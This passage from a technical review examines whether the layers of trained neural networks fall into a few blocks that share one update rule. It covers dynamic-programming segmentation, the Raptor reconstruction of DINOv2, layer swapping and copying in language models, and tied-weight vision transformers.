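A division into k blocks costs the sum of E over its blocks plus β(k − 1), where β is a penalty for each boundary. Dynamic programming finds the cheapest division:

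1. Compute E(i, j) for every run of consecutive layers.
2. Let F(j) be the lowest cost of dividing layers 1 to j. Start with F(0) = −β, and for j = 1, …, N compute F(j) = min_{i<j} [F(i) + E(i+1, j) + β].
3. Note which i gave each minimum. Following these notes back from layer N gives the boundaries.

The method works because, once we fix where the last block starts, the best way to divide the earlier layers does not depend on the layers in that block.

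The dynamic programme is hardly needed for small networks, because one can try every division. Twelve layers split into three contiguous blocks in only 55 ways, and into any number of blocks in 2,048 ways. With 36 layers there are 595 ways to make three blocks but 34 billion divisions in total, while the dynamic programme needs just 666 values of E. Each value takes little computation, because the sums of Θ(l)ᵀΘ(l), Θ(l)ᵀY(l) and ‖Y(l)‖² over a run of layers determine both its shared coefficients and their error.

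Listing all 55 costs also shows how precisely each boundary can be located. If moving a boundary by one layer barely changes the cost, its exact position is uncertain. Dividing each layer's equations by the typical size of its unexplained step helps here, as it does in a pooled fit. Otherwise the boundaries gather around the layers with the largest steps.

The penalty β is in effect the amount of accuracy we would give up to have one rule fewer, so statistics alone cannot determine it. With thousands of tokens per layer, a criterion such as Akaike's would usually add blocks until every layer had its own. Reporting the error on held-out texts for every number of blocks, from one (the pooled fit) to N (the per-layer fit), is more informative because it shows how soon the error levels off.

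Even a large improvement does not prove that the rule changes abruptly. If a coefficient rises by equal amounts across 12 layers, three blocks of four layers explain 90% of its variance, although it has no abrupt change. Blocks also improve the fit when the coefficients of different layers are unrelated. Three blocks chosen in advance then explain 18% of the variance on average (2/11) by chance, and the best of the 55 possible divisions explains more.

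A quadratic curve in depth is a fair comparison for three blocks because it has the same number of coefficients. One can test the two by leaving out one layer at a time, as in the previous section. If one rule holds throughout a block, a rule fitted to the block's other layers predicts the left-out layer's steps about as well as a rule fitted to that layer itself.

### Hidden regimes and regimes set by the state

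A switching model assumes that at each time the system is in one of K hidden regimes, each with its own rule. A table gives the probability of moving from one regime to another. Fitting first estimates how probable each regime is at each time, given how well its rule predicts the motion. It then refits every rule using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps.

This is useful for a single recording of a machine that switches at unknown moments. In a network, if we assume that all tokens share a regime at each layer, thousands of tokens provide evidence for each layer's assignment. The probabilities are then close to 0 or 1, and the switching model just sorts layers into groups.

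Unlike the segmentation above, it lets a regime return, so that layers 2 to 4 and 8 to 10 might share a rule. This raises the number of ways to divide 12 layers into three groups from 55 to 86,526. (Carson and Reisizadeh fitted switching models to language models in 2025, but along the generated text, which is a different time axis.)

Regimes can also depend on the state. Hybrid-SINDy, which Mangan, Askham and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Model selection for hybrid dynamical systems via sparse regression*, groups the data by state instead of by time:

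1. For each recorded state, find the K most similar ones, for example in position and velocity.
2. Fit sparse equations to each of these clusters, using several thresholds.
3. Run each equation forward from similar states in separate recordings, and score its errors with the Akaike criterion.
4. Keep the equations that score well, and count how often each form appears across the clusters.

One test of Hybrid-SINDy used a simulated hopping robot, modeled as a mass on a spring. The spring pushes only while it is compressed, so the robot's height determines which of two equations applies. Hybrid-SINDy recovered both equations and made mistakes only near the height where the equation changes, because clusters there contain data from both.

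In the other test, a disease spread among schoolchildren at a rate of 16.8 in term and 5.2 in the holidays. Mangan and colleagues recovered both rates from five years of simulated daily counts, although the clusters contained no dates. They could do so because the numbers of susceptible and infected children mostly fell in different ranges in term and in the holidays. If the same numbers had been common in both, the clusters would have mixed the term and holiday rules.

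If the layer index sets the regimes, every token crosses from one to the next at the same depth. Clustering by state may still find these regimes, because states at different depths are often far apart. But then we can't tell from the clusters whether the layer or the state determines the rule, as with the scalar network in the second section.

The two cases differ in when each token switches regimes. Suppose a coordinate grows by 10% per layer in one regime and shrinks by 10% per layer in the other.

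- If the regime changes after layer 6, a token that starts at 1 and a token that starts at 1.5 both turn round after six layers.
- If the regime changes when the coordinate passes 2, the first token turns round after eight layers and the second after four.

We can check whether tokens with large and small values follow different rules within the same layer near a fitted boundary. In a real network, the rule may well change with both depth and state, because each layer has its own weights and its nonlinear functions respond differently to different states.

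### The block-recurrent hypothesis

The most thorough study of shared rules is *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* by Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025). It concerns vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and carry one vector for each patch, plus a "class token" that gathers information about the whole image. Write f_l(x) for the table of vectors after layer l when the input is image x. The block-recurrent hypothesis is that, for every layer l,

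average over x of ‖f_l(x) − (B_k^(n_k) ∘ … ∘ B_1^(n_1))(x)‖ ≤ ε, with n₁ + … + n_k = l.

Here B_j^(n_j) means n_j successive applications of block B_j. The number of blocks k is much smaller than the number of layers, but the replacement needs as much computation as the original. Because the condition covers every layer, the blocks have to reproduce the whole path through the network, not just its output.

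The definition does not fix the tolerance ε, so the hypothesis is a matter of degree. Read literally, the definition also allows a different set of blocks for each l, but Jacobs and colleagues test a stricter version that uses one set for the whole network.

Each block is a full transformer layer with about seven million weights, so the result is not a compact equation. If layers cannot share even a rule this flexible, a shared equation with a few hundred terms is very unlikely to work, but success with the flexible rule does not mean that the short equation would work.

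To place the boundaries, Jacobs and colleagues compute the cosine similarity S_ij between each token's vectors at layers i and j, averaged over images. A block's score is the average of S over all pairs of layers in it, and they use dynamic programming to find the contiguous division with the highest total score. They call this a max-cut because it puts dissimilar layers into different blocks.

This score favours short blocks because the average includes each layer's perfect similarity to itself. A block of one layer therefore always scores 1, the maximum. If all pairs of different layers were equally similar, the best division would cut off blocks of the smallest length allowed. For this reason the algorithm has a minimum block length, and the boundaries may depend on it.

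They applied the method to the 12-layer version of DINOv2, an image model in wide use, with these results:

- two blocks: layers 1–7 and 8–12;
- three blocks: layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12;
- four blocks: layers 1–4, 5–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

The max-cut uses the similarity of states, whereas the objective E(i, j) uses the error in predicting steps, so the two can give different blocks. A run of layers with small steps has similar states whatever the layers compute, even if one layer undoes another's step. A single large step can lead the max-cut to place a boundary between layers that follow the same rule.

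On CIFAR-100, a smaller image test, the max-cut division often did better than the average random division by more than a standard deviation. The comparison used ten random contiguous divisions and ten in which a block's layers could be scattered. With two blocks, only ten other contiguous divisions exist. The similarity of states is therefore a useful guide to where to place boundaries, but this comparison doesn't test whether the network has sharp ones.

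### Training the shared blocks

Jacobs and colleagues call the replacement network Raptor. They train it to reproduce DINOv2's recorded states in two stages. First, each block learns its own run of layers separately. Its loss is

λ × (error from the true previous state) + (1 − λ) × (error from the block's own previous prediction).

The first term is one-step prediction and the second is a rollout. The weight λ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first five of 20 passes through the images. The blocks are then connected and trained together for another 20 passes, using only the rollout from the first state to the last.

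They measure what the final state still contains by training a linear classifier on it, along with similar small readouts for two tasks that need a prediction for every pixel. Segmentation labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, and its score measures how much the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. Depth estimation predicts how far away the scene is at each pixel.

| Network | Classification accuracy (ImageNet) | Segmentation score (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
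|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, 12 separate layers | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

Two blocks keep 96% of the original's classification accuracy, three keep 98%, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Three blocks lose more on the other tasks, keeping about 91% of the segmentation score and raising the depth-estimation error by 7%. On both of these tasks, even four blocks do worse than the smaller DINOv2, which has about as many weights as three Raptor blocks.

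A classifier only needs the features that separate kinds of objects, and these can survive errors that blur the details of single patches. Classification accuracy therefore overstates how faithful the replacement is. The error in the states at each layer is a more relevant measure for a depth equation.

Adding the parts of the training procedure one at a time shows how much each contributes to the three-block model:

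| Training | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-step prediction only | 3.9% |
| With rollouts, as the one-step weight falls to 0 | 72.7% |
| With a layer embedding | 75.2% |
| With extra weight on the class token in the last block | 76.7% |
| With all blocks trained together | 82.4% |
| With the classifier adjusted to the new states | 83.0% |

The collapse to 3.9% matters for every method in the preceding sections, because regression on recorded steps is one-step training. A block that learns only from true states is never trained on the slightly wrong states it produces itself. Boundaries that minimise E(i, j) can also give good one-step predictions but a useless rollout. Because there are so few candidates, one can run the best ten or so divisions from the first state to the last and choose the one with the lowest rollout error.

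### Blocks that still receive the layer number

Raptor's layers do not follow quite the same rule within a block, because each block also receives a learned embedding of the layer it is standing in for. A small network turns the depth into more than 2,000 multipliers, which scale each coordinate of what attention adds, what the feed-forward network adds and what the block outputs. Jacobs and colleagues say that this makes Raptor a non-autonomous system.

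The embedding network has only about 40,000 weights per block, compared with seven million in the block itself, and the layers within a block still share most of their computation. But scaling each coordinate separately allows much more varied changes than the layer-wide speed c(s) of the second section, which multiplies the whole step by one number. Raptor mixes two forms of depth equation, with most coefficients constant within a block and some varying with depth.

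In the ablation, the embedding added 2.5 percentage points, but this was measured before the blocks had trained together. The ablation includes no fully trained model without the embedding, and joint training might make up for its absence or make the model rely on it more. The 83.0% is therefore evidence for three rules with adjustments at each layer. We don't know how accurate three unchanging rules would be after full training.

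### Evidence that the layers are interchangeable

Similar states do not imply similar functions, so Jacobs and colleagues also replaced one, two or three of DINOv2's layers with copies of other layers, without further training. Accuracy stayed high when the copy came from the same block and collapsed when it came from a different block.

This test uses the original layers and no fitted model, so it is good evidence that neighbouring layers within a block do similar things to the states they receive. However, layers in the same block are also closer together. In the three-block division they are 2.4 layers apart on average, compared with 5.5 for layers in different blocks. Even if layers changed gradually, with no boundaries, copies of more distant layers would still do more damage. Comparing pairs at equal distances, such as layers 6 and 7 with layers 7 and 8, would separate the effect of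 the boundary from that of distance.

In a larger DINOv2 model, the angle through which a token's vector turns at each layer also changed abruptly at the block boundaries. This is only partly independent evidence for the blocks, because the cosine of that angle is the similarity between neighbouring layers, which the max-cut used to place the boundaries.

The same analysis found that directions stabilise towards the end of the network, and that a path bends back after a small perturbation. A single linear map fitted across all layers to normalised group averages had eigenvalues just inside the unit circle. Because this fit pools all the layers, it cannot show whether they fall into separate regimes.

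The most serious objection is that Jacobs and colleagues found Raptor reconstructs the states of an untrained vision transformer better than those of a trained one. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when they removed the connections that copy each layer's input forward, so copying alone doesn't explain the result. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that training has taught the network to reuse a computation.

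Training can improve or worsen the reconstruction. Stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, made the layers' states more similar and improved the reconstruction. When a network trained for too long and began to memorise its examples, the reconstruction of the class token got worse. The paper attributes the block structure partly to the architecture and partly to training.

The DINOv2 accuracies are stronger evidence than the reconstruction scores, because an untrained network can't classify images and so has no such ability for Raptor to preserve. Studies of shared rules in other networks should include an untrained copy of the network as a control.

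Raptor does not show how few blocks are enough. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that Raptor still has several distinct blocks and performs worse than the network it approximates. Others train a vision transformer with a single block from the start, as in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026).

### Stages in language models

For language models, most of the evidence comes from deleting, moving or copying layers. These interventions test different properties:

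| Intervention | What success means |
|---|---|
| Delete a layer | The model can do without its step |
| Exchange two layers | Their order matters little |
| Replace one layer with a copy of another | One layer's function can stand in for the other's |
| Run a group of layers twice | The group can usefully act on its own output |

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without further training, the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

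Together with measurements of attention and of individual neurons, these results led them to propose four stages:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The following layers build up features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about halfway, the layers turn these features into candidate next tokens.
4. The last layer or layers sharpen the final choice.

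Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and note that several stages can overlap. The stages describe what the layers contribute, so layers within a stage need not use the same rule.

Tolerance to layer exchanges also doesn't imply a shared rule, since unrelated small updates can nearly commute. In fact, *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that models that repeat the same layers by design tolerated exchanges less well than a standard model did.

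Copying one layer over others is the more direct test, and it gives mixed results. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B and of BERT, an older language model, with copies of the centre layer. This did more damage than anything else they tried, including skipping the same layers or running them in random order. Yet the states in the middle of Llama2-7B are very similar to one another. They conclude that the middle layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions on it.

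The test is severe because the centre layer may not be a good average of its neighbours. For example, if it adds a constant vector to every token, 15 copies add that vector 15 times, whereas the original layers may add 15 different vectors. Raptor avoids this problem by training the shared block to fit the whole run of layers. Plain copies fail, so one existing layer cannot replace the whole middle of the network, but a fitted rule might still work.

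Replacing one layer at a time changes the model less. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measured how much each replacement changes GPT-2 medium's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The model has 24 layers, and Garcia tested all 276 pairs, counting a pair as similar if its value was below 0.10. Of the 23 neighbouring pairs, all were similar except the first two layers, which had a value of 2.60. Most pairs within layers 3 to 12 (counting from 0) were also similar, which suggests that these layers form a block.

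Results differ in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 neighbouring pairs of layers had values below 0.05, but in Qwen3-8B no pair fell below 0.10. Exchanging two layers never had a larger effect than replacement in the models tested, and in Qwen3-8B the two tests identified different layers as redundant. Deleting three layers chosen by the exchange test raised perplexity by 10%, while deleting three chosen by the replacement test raised it by 48%.

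Garcia also averaged the weights of two layers, which sometimes did far more damage than replacing one layer with the other. One should therefore fit a shared rule to the layers' steps instead of averaging their weights.

### Where the boundaries fall

Some studies locate the boundaries with an algorithm. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) trains an affine map at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models to predict the next token from that layer's state. It then compares the directions that the maps at neighbouring layers rely on most. The similarity rises over the first layers, stays nearly level, and falls towards the end. Two breakpoints divide the depth into three phases, which cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. The middle phase is longer in deeper models, while the other two have nearly the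 same number of layers as in shallower ones.

The breakpoint positions barely depended on how many directions the comparison used. But the number of phases was fixed in advance, because the method always places one breakpoint in each half of the network. A smooth rise and fall would also give two breakpoints, just as segmentation divides even a straight line into blocks. The result is good evidence that the middle of a language model differs from its ends, but weaker evidence that the changes are abrupt.

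In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the token probabilities that different layers of Qwen3-8B would produce are, and how accuracy on exam questions changed when they skipped or repeated a run of layers. Both measurements indicated boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of the model's 36 layers. Accuracy collapsed when the skipped or repeated run crossed layer 6. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 did little harm.

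Repeating layers 18 to 22 even raised accuracy slightly. *From Growing to Looping* found that running four middle layers twice improved performance on some simple reasoning tasks without further training. These layers can evidently work on their own output. Layers that share one rule would need to do this, but layers with quite different rules can do it too. Westerhoff and colleagues describe their result as correlational, and it covers one model and one set of questions.

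The number of stages depends on what one measures. Sun and colleagues counted four or five groups of layers with similar states in Llama2-13B. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) divides the layers into three stages, which turn language into concepts, reason with them and turn the result back into language. Nearly all these studies separate the first few layers and the last ones from the middle layers. Kayal and Dashti's single linear map for Qwen2.5-3B also failed mainly at the first three transitions and the last.

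### Shared rules fitted to a language model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a few shared rules to a language model's steps and estimated the boundaries between them from the data. The closest is *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which compresses existing Qwen3 models by replacing every group of two or three neighbouring layers with one block that runs two or three times.

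The shared weights start as a copy of the group's first layer. Each later pass through the block adds a rank-64 correction, which starts as the best rank-64 approximation to the difference between the original layer's weights and the shared ones. Each pass also has its own normalisation scales, and a gate adjusts the corrections for each token. The whole model then trains on 22 billion tokens to match the original model's predictions.

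Folding the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B into 18 blocks reduced the model from 4.02 to 2.27 billion parameters. The folded model kept an average of 84% of the original's scores on eight benchmarks, or 79% when trained on a more general mixture of text. Qwen3-8B, folded in groups of three layers and trained on that same mixture, kept 74%, though the change of model may partly explain the lower figure.

Zhang and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for layers 18 apart. But neighbouring layers' weights are not similar, since the difference between them is larger than the weights of either layer. Sharing weights also worked better between neighbours. After training on 197 million tokens, a model that tied neighbouring layers scored 0.498 on a set of commonsense tests, against 0.468 for one that tied layers 18 apart. With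 ten times as much training, the gap narrowed to 0.535 against 0.521.

This is evidence that one block can do much of the work of two neighbouring layers. It is weaker evidence for regimes than Raptor, for several reasons:

- The groups have a fixed size, so the method cannot discover where a rule changes.
- Eighteen blocks for 36 layers is far from a handful.
- Every pass has corrections of its own, which makes the rule depend on the layer.
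- Training matches the predictions only, so the states inside the folded model may follow a different path from the original's.

*Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) describes models that also reuse contiguous blocks of layers. This reuse is built into their design, so they provide little evidence about networks with separate weights.

The missing fit would take little compute for a model like Pythia-160M. With 16 coordinates and a second-order library, one could fit all 55 ways of dividing the 12 layers into three blocks. The best division could then be compared on held-out texts with a single rule for all layers, a rule that varies quadratically with depth, and a separate rule for each layer. The average phases of Lombardo and colleagues would put the boundaries after about layers 2 and 9. If the best division had similar boundaries, and if copying a layer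 to another position did more damage across a boundary than over the same distance within a block, the phases would correspond to shared rules. If three blocks did no better than the quadratic rule, there would be no reason to prefer abrupt changes in the rule to gradual ones.

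## Networks trained with one shared block

Training a network with tied weights and comparing its accuracy with an untied network's tests whether some network with one rule could do the same task. It doesn't test whether the layers of an existing untied network follow one rule. On images, a wide enough tied network comes close to an untied one, though how close depends on the training recipe. In language models, repeated layers improve the model clearly less than new layers that need the same computation.

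### One block applied 12 or 24 times

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* trains bViT, a vision transformer that applies a single block over and over:

x(l+1) = F(x(l)).

The block receives no layer number, so it is an autonomous discrete rule for the complete table of vectors. Each bViT applies its block as many times as the matching untied network has layers, so both require the same amount of computation. Both are trained with the same recipe on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

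| Width | Layers or steps | Parameters, untied | Parameters, tied | Accuracy, untied | Accuracy, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 22.0M | 2.5M | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| 768 | 12 | 86.6M | 8.6M | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 1,024 | 24 | 304.3M | 14.6M | 80.8% | 80.5% |

At width 1,024, the difference between the tied and untied networks is within the margin of error. At width 768, the tied network is one percentage point behind with a tenth of the parameters, but at width 384 it is ten points behind.

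More steps don't close the gap at width 384. Going from 12 to 18 steps barely changed the accuracy, and going from 6 to 48 attention heads had just as little effect, while widening the network raised it steadily. Dividing the 12 applications among distinct blocks also raised accuracy, to 72.9% with two blocks, 75.4% with three, 76.4% with four and 78.1% with six. Six blocks, each used twice, were practically as good as twelve.

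The effect of width may come from the additional weights in the shared block or from the additional room in the state, which could, for instance, carry information about how far the computation has progressed. Adding a learned vector that marks the step raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, but this test covered only width 768, where there was little accuracy left to recover.

### The same weights at different steps

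In bViT, head 5 is the same head at every step, so one can follow it through the computation, whereas in an untied network head 5 of one layer has no particular relation to head 5 of the next. The heads attend to the main object most reliably around the middle of the computation. If one stops early and classifies from the current state, accuracy stays low for about six steps and then rises sharply. Images synthesised to excite a single neuron show simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones.

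A pruning experiment gives stronger evidence that different steps depend on different parts of the block. It splits each weight matrix into its singular directions and estimates from gradients how much each direction matters at each step. Removing 60% of the directions in attention's value matrix, chosen separately for each step, left the network with an accuracy of about 54%. Removing the same 60% at every step left it with about 23%. Assigning the separate choices to the wrong steps also lowered accuracy.

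The function is the same at every step, so these differences come from the states it receives.

### Varying only the feed-forward part

*One Block, Multiple Depths* keeps one recurrent block but lets its feed-forward weights change with depth. The model, reViT, stores E complete feed-forward networks, called experts, and mixes their weights:

W(s) = g₁(s) W₁ + … + g_E(s) W_E, with s = l/(N−1).

The mixing weights g are positive and add up to 1. A small network with 16 hidden units computes them from the depth s alone, so they are the same for every image and token. The model mixes the experts' weights first and then runs a single feed-forward network, so extra experts add almost no computation. Tong and colleagues use the same kind of sum to generate weights, but here it has at most eight terms. Attention and the normalisation scales do not change with depth.

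With one expert, reViT is a fully tied network. Its ImageNet accuracies, in percent, are:

| Size | E = 1 (tied) | E = 2 | E = 3 | E = 4 | E = 8 | Untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 12 steps | 70.6 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 79.9 |
| Base, 12 steps | 76.4 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Large, 24 steps | 78.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.1 |

In the two larger networks, adding a second expert restores more than 80% of what full sharing loses. With two experts, the feed-forward weights move along a straight line between two endpoints, so one number per layer gives their position. The small network needs more experts and uses them more fully. With eight experts stored, the mixed weights in the first feed-forward matrix have an effective 7.3 independent directions in the small network and 4.0 in the large one, even though the large one has twice as many steps.

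Letting the layers vary more freely did not improve the result. A tied small network in which every layer has its own rank-64 correction to the attention and feed-forward matrices reached 77.6%, compared with 78.2% for four experts, even though it stores more parameters. This was a single run, so the ranking is uncertain.

The dominant expert changes only a few times along the network, and each expert dominates a continuous stretch of depth. These stretches resemble the stages in the previous section but are weak evidence for those stages, because a small smooth function of one number tends to produce such stretches anyway.

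### Why the two studies disagree about full sharing

At the base and large sizes, bViT is 1.0 and 0.3 points less accurate than its untied counterpart, while the fully tied reViT is 6.4 and 5.8 points less accurate than its own. Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the untied networks, which are 3.9 and 3.3 points more accurate in the reViT study than in the bViT study. The reViT study's tied networks are also 1.5 and 2.2 points less accurate than bViT.

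The bViT recipe leaves out stochastic depth to keep the comparison simple. This may hurt large untied networks, which have the most parameters to overfit with. The reViT study instead follows DeiT III, a recipe developed for untied networks, which may suit tied ones poorly. Using the same recipe for both kinds of network may therefore favor one of them, and tuning it separately for each would give a better estimate of how much sharing weights reduces performance.

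### Depth dependence or a more flexible rule

Using several experts makes the rule depend on depth, but it also gives the model more weights. A variant of reViT separates these effects by computing the mixing weights from the image's current features, without any depth signal. Its next state depends only on the current one, so the network is autonomous. With four experts in the small size, this variant reached 77.7%, compared with 78.2% for the depth-driven version and 70.6% for the fully tied one. More than 90% of the improvement over the fully tied version therefore did not require a depth signal.

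The features may still reveal the depth, as in the second section's example of a rule that determines the layer from the state. One test is to measure how much of the variation in the mixing weights the step number explains. If it explains nearly all of it, the network is in effect inferring the step number from its features. The extra weights are useful for something other than depth if the mixing weights differ greatly between images at the same step.

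Two further results suggest that an explicit depth signal is more dependable. Another state-driven variant, which chooses each step's weights from the previous step's state, reached 77.9% in the same test. But it did no better than plain tying when the models learned to reproduce the outputs of DINOv2, the image model from the previous section. When random steps were missing during training, the depth-driven model had a segmentation score of 44.4, against about 35.6 for the feature-driven one.

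After this training, the same depth-driven model can run with 8 to 24 steps. Its score rises from 40.3 at 8 steps to 44.9 at 16 and is 44.7 at 24. Unlike a differential equation solver using a finer grid, the model doesn't shorten its steps when it takes more of them, so the state can move much further in 24 steps than in 8. The better score therefore doesn't show that the model approximates one underlying differential equation.

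### Tied networks with continuous depth

The first attempts to build image classifiers from a single differential equation had limited success on ImageNet. In *MALI*, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2021) developed a solver that needs little memory and, to their knowledge, were the first to make it feasible to train such models on ImageNet. They reported beating a well-tuned residual network, but Sander and colleagues judged that the continuous models with shared weights of that time performed only about as well as ResNet-18, a small 18-layer network.

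Sander and colleagues started from tied weights and then gave them up. Their networks have four stages, which process the image at different resolutions, and the blocks in each stage share their weights. Even before untying, then, the network has four rules and not one. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train the tied network, with four blocks per stage for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.
2. Copy the weights into a deeper network, with 64 blocks in the third stage for CIFAR-10 and 100 blocks in every stage for ImageNet.
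3. Untie the copies and train briefly, for five epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, where only the third stage changes, and three on ImageNet.

Accuracy rose from 95.25% to 95.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 75.1% on ImageNet. A standard untied ResNet-101 reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.8% on ImageNet, though it is not an exact counterpart.

Because of the factor 1/N, each block in the deeper network takes a shorter step, so copying the weights amounts to solving the same equation on a finer grid. Accuracy stayed above 94.5% and 72%, which suggests that each tied stage behaves much like a differential equation.

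The improvement after untying the weights is weaker evidence that the layers need different rules, because the networks also trained for longer, at a low learning rate. Sander and colleagues do not report results for a deepened network trained equally long with its weights still tied. That comparison would show how much of the two-point improvement on ImageNet comes from the separate weights.

More recently, Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues compared three solvers by training small versions of bViT itself as differential equations on CIFAR-100 (*Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, 2026). Euler's method with steps of size one is the same as repeating the block. Heun's method evaluates the block twice per step, and the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates it four times.

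| Block evaluations | Euler | Heun | RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 65.5% |
| 24 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| 48 | 68.1% | 67.0% | 66.5% |

With the same amount of computation, simply repeating the block works at least as well as using more accurate solvers. Gruszczynski and colleagues point out that the block and the solver train together, so changing the solver in effect changes the architecture, and there is no fixed equation for a better solver to approximate more closely.

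The output F(z) of a residual block already contains its input z, so the rate of change is F(z) − z. It is easy to pass F(z) itself to the solver by mistake, which adds the state a second time at every step. In their experiments with one block and Euler's method, this mistake lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points.

On CIFAR-100, untied networks were again more accurate than tied ones for the same computation, but less accurate for the same number of parameters. The tied block also has to be stopped at the right step. A block trained to run for 12 steps had an accuracy of 65.8% after 12 steps and 2.9% after 60. The block receives no information about depth, but choosing when to read its output still builds some of that information into the model.

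### A continuous block with a control signal

Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, replaces two of the six layers in a small language model with a differential equation,

dH/dτ = α F(H, τ, u).

H is the table of token vectors, τ is the depth within the block, u is a control signal, and α is a learned scale. The equation is non-autonomous as written, but Jemley then defines F as a small feed-forward network that takes only H and u as input, so τ appears only on the left side of the definition.

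If the program follows the definition, the equation is autonomous for every fixed u, and changing u gives a different autonomous equation. F also contains no attention, so each token's vector moves independently of the others within the block, and the limits on autonomous differential equations from the second section apply to each vector separately. If the program passes τ to the network, the equation is not autonomous and those limits do not apply. The code is public, so this can be checked.

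In one test, the model completed "The movie was" with "good" or "bad". Setting u to +1 gave "good" a probability of 98.0%, and setting it to −1 gave "bad" a probability of 88.1%. Under the autonomous interpretation, one constant signal is enough to steer the model this way, and the rule need not change with depth.

The model is weak evidence that an autonomous block can replace ordinary layers. Its other four layers keep their own weights. It was compared with a standard model after each had trained for only 500 steps, when their losses were 6.45 and 6.47 (perplexities above 600). Neither had learned much by then, so we can't tell much from their similar losses about how the block would perform after full training.

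Jemley also compared the four Euler steps used in training with a precise solver. The two paths differed by 0.068%, which Jemley takes as proof that the rule is intrinsically continuous. However, close agreement is expected with such short steps. The learned scale α was 0.065 in the first experiment, and for the simple equation dx/dτ = −0.065x, four Euler steps come within 0.053% of the exact solution. The result also does not show whether the rule depends on depth, because a smooth non-autonomous equation with equally short steps would produce close agreement too.

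### What repeated layers are worth in language models

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models that each execute 20 layers per token. The first two and last two layers always have their own weights. The 16 in between are either all different or consist of a shorter group that runs two, four or eight times. The models' losses follow a law in which repeating the group r times has the same effect as enlarging it:

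effective parameters = N_once + r^φ N_rec.

N_once counts the parameters that run once, and N_rec counts those in the repeated group. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so a group that runs four times is worth about 1.9 groups with different weights. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an untied model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an untied model with 1 billion. The gap did not close with scale. In a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs, the four-pass model was still 0.061 nats behind the untied one.

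*Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same architecture in nearly 600 runs but kept the repeated group fixed while varying the number of passes. When every pass is fully trained, its law makes two passes worth 1.91 different groups and four passes worth 2.50, with a ceiling of 3.04 for any number of passes. The first law makes two passes worth only 1.38. It fits all the pass counts with one exponent, so it may understate the gain from the second pass. In both laws, each further pass adds less than the one before.

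Two passes can still be a reasonable choice if memory is scarce. A two-pass model with 344 million parameters had a loss of 2.36, against 2.37 for an untied model with 471 million, but the two-pass model used 8% more training compute. If model size isn't limited, separate weights are the better choice under Xiong and colleagues' law.

Schwethelm and colleagues also found that φ rose from 0.45 to 0.65 when they ran two parallel residual streams between the passes. As with the wider bViT, sharing weights did less harm when the state was larger. Part of the rise may come from an uneven comparison, because the untied models did not get the second stream.

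### Why success with one rule does not settle how an untied network computes

The wider image models seem to need little depth dependence for good accuracy. Two or three sets of feed-forward weights, mixed according to depth, come within about one percentage point of the accuracy of fully untied weights, and a single richer rule that responds to the state may do nearly as well. Language models may benefit more from separate rules, and the language results provide no evidence on sharing the first and last layers.

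But one rule can reproduce a network's output without following its path, as the small examples in the second section showed. The distilled reViT models are a real example. They learned to reproduce only DINOv2's final states. *One Block, Multiple Depths* then found the DINOv2 layer most similar to each step of the student, measuring how similarly the two networks arrange the same images. For the fully tied student, that layer was never later than layer 7 of 12, yet the student reached 79.4% accuracy, against DINOv2's 84.5%. It had learned much of what DINOv2's output contains without passing through similar late states. For the student with eight experts, the most similar layer advanced almost evenly to layer 12.

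We also could not infer how similar an untied network's layers are from a failure with tied weights. The small bViT lost ten points, but this could be because its block is too narrow to learn the task with one rule.

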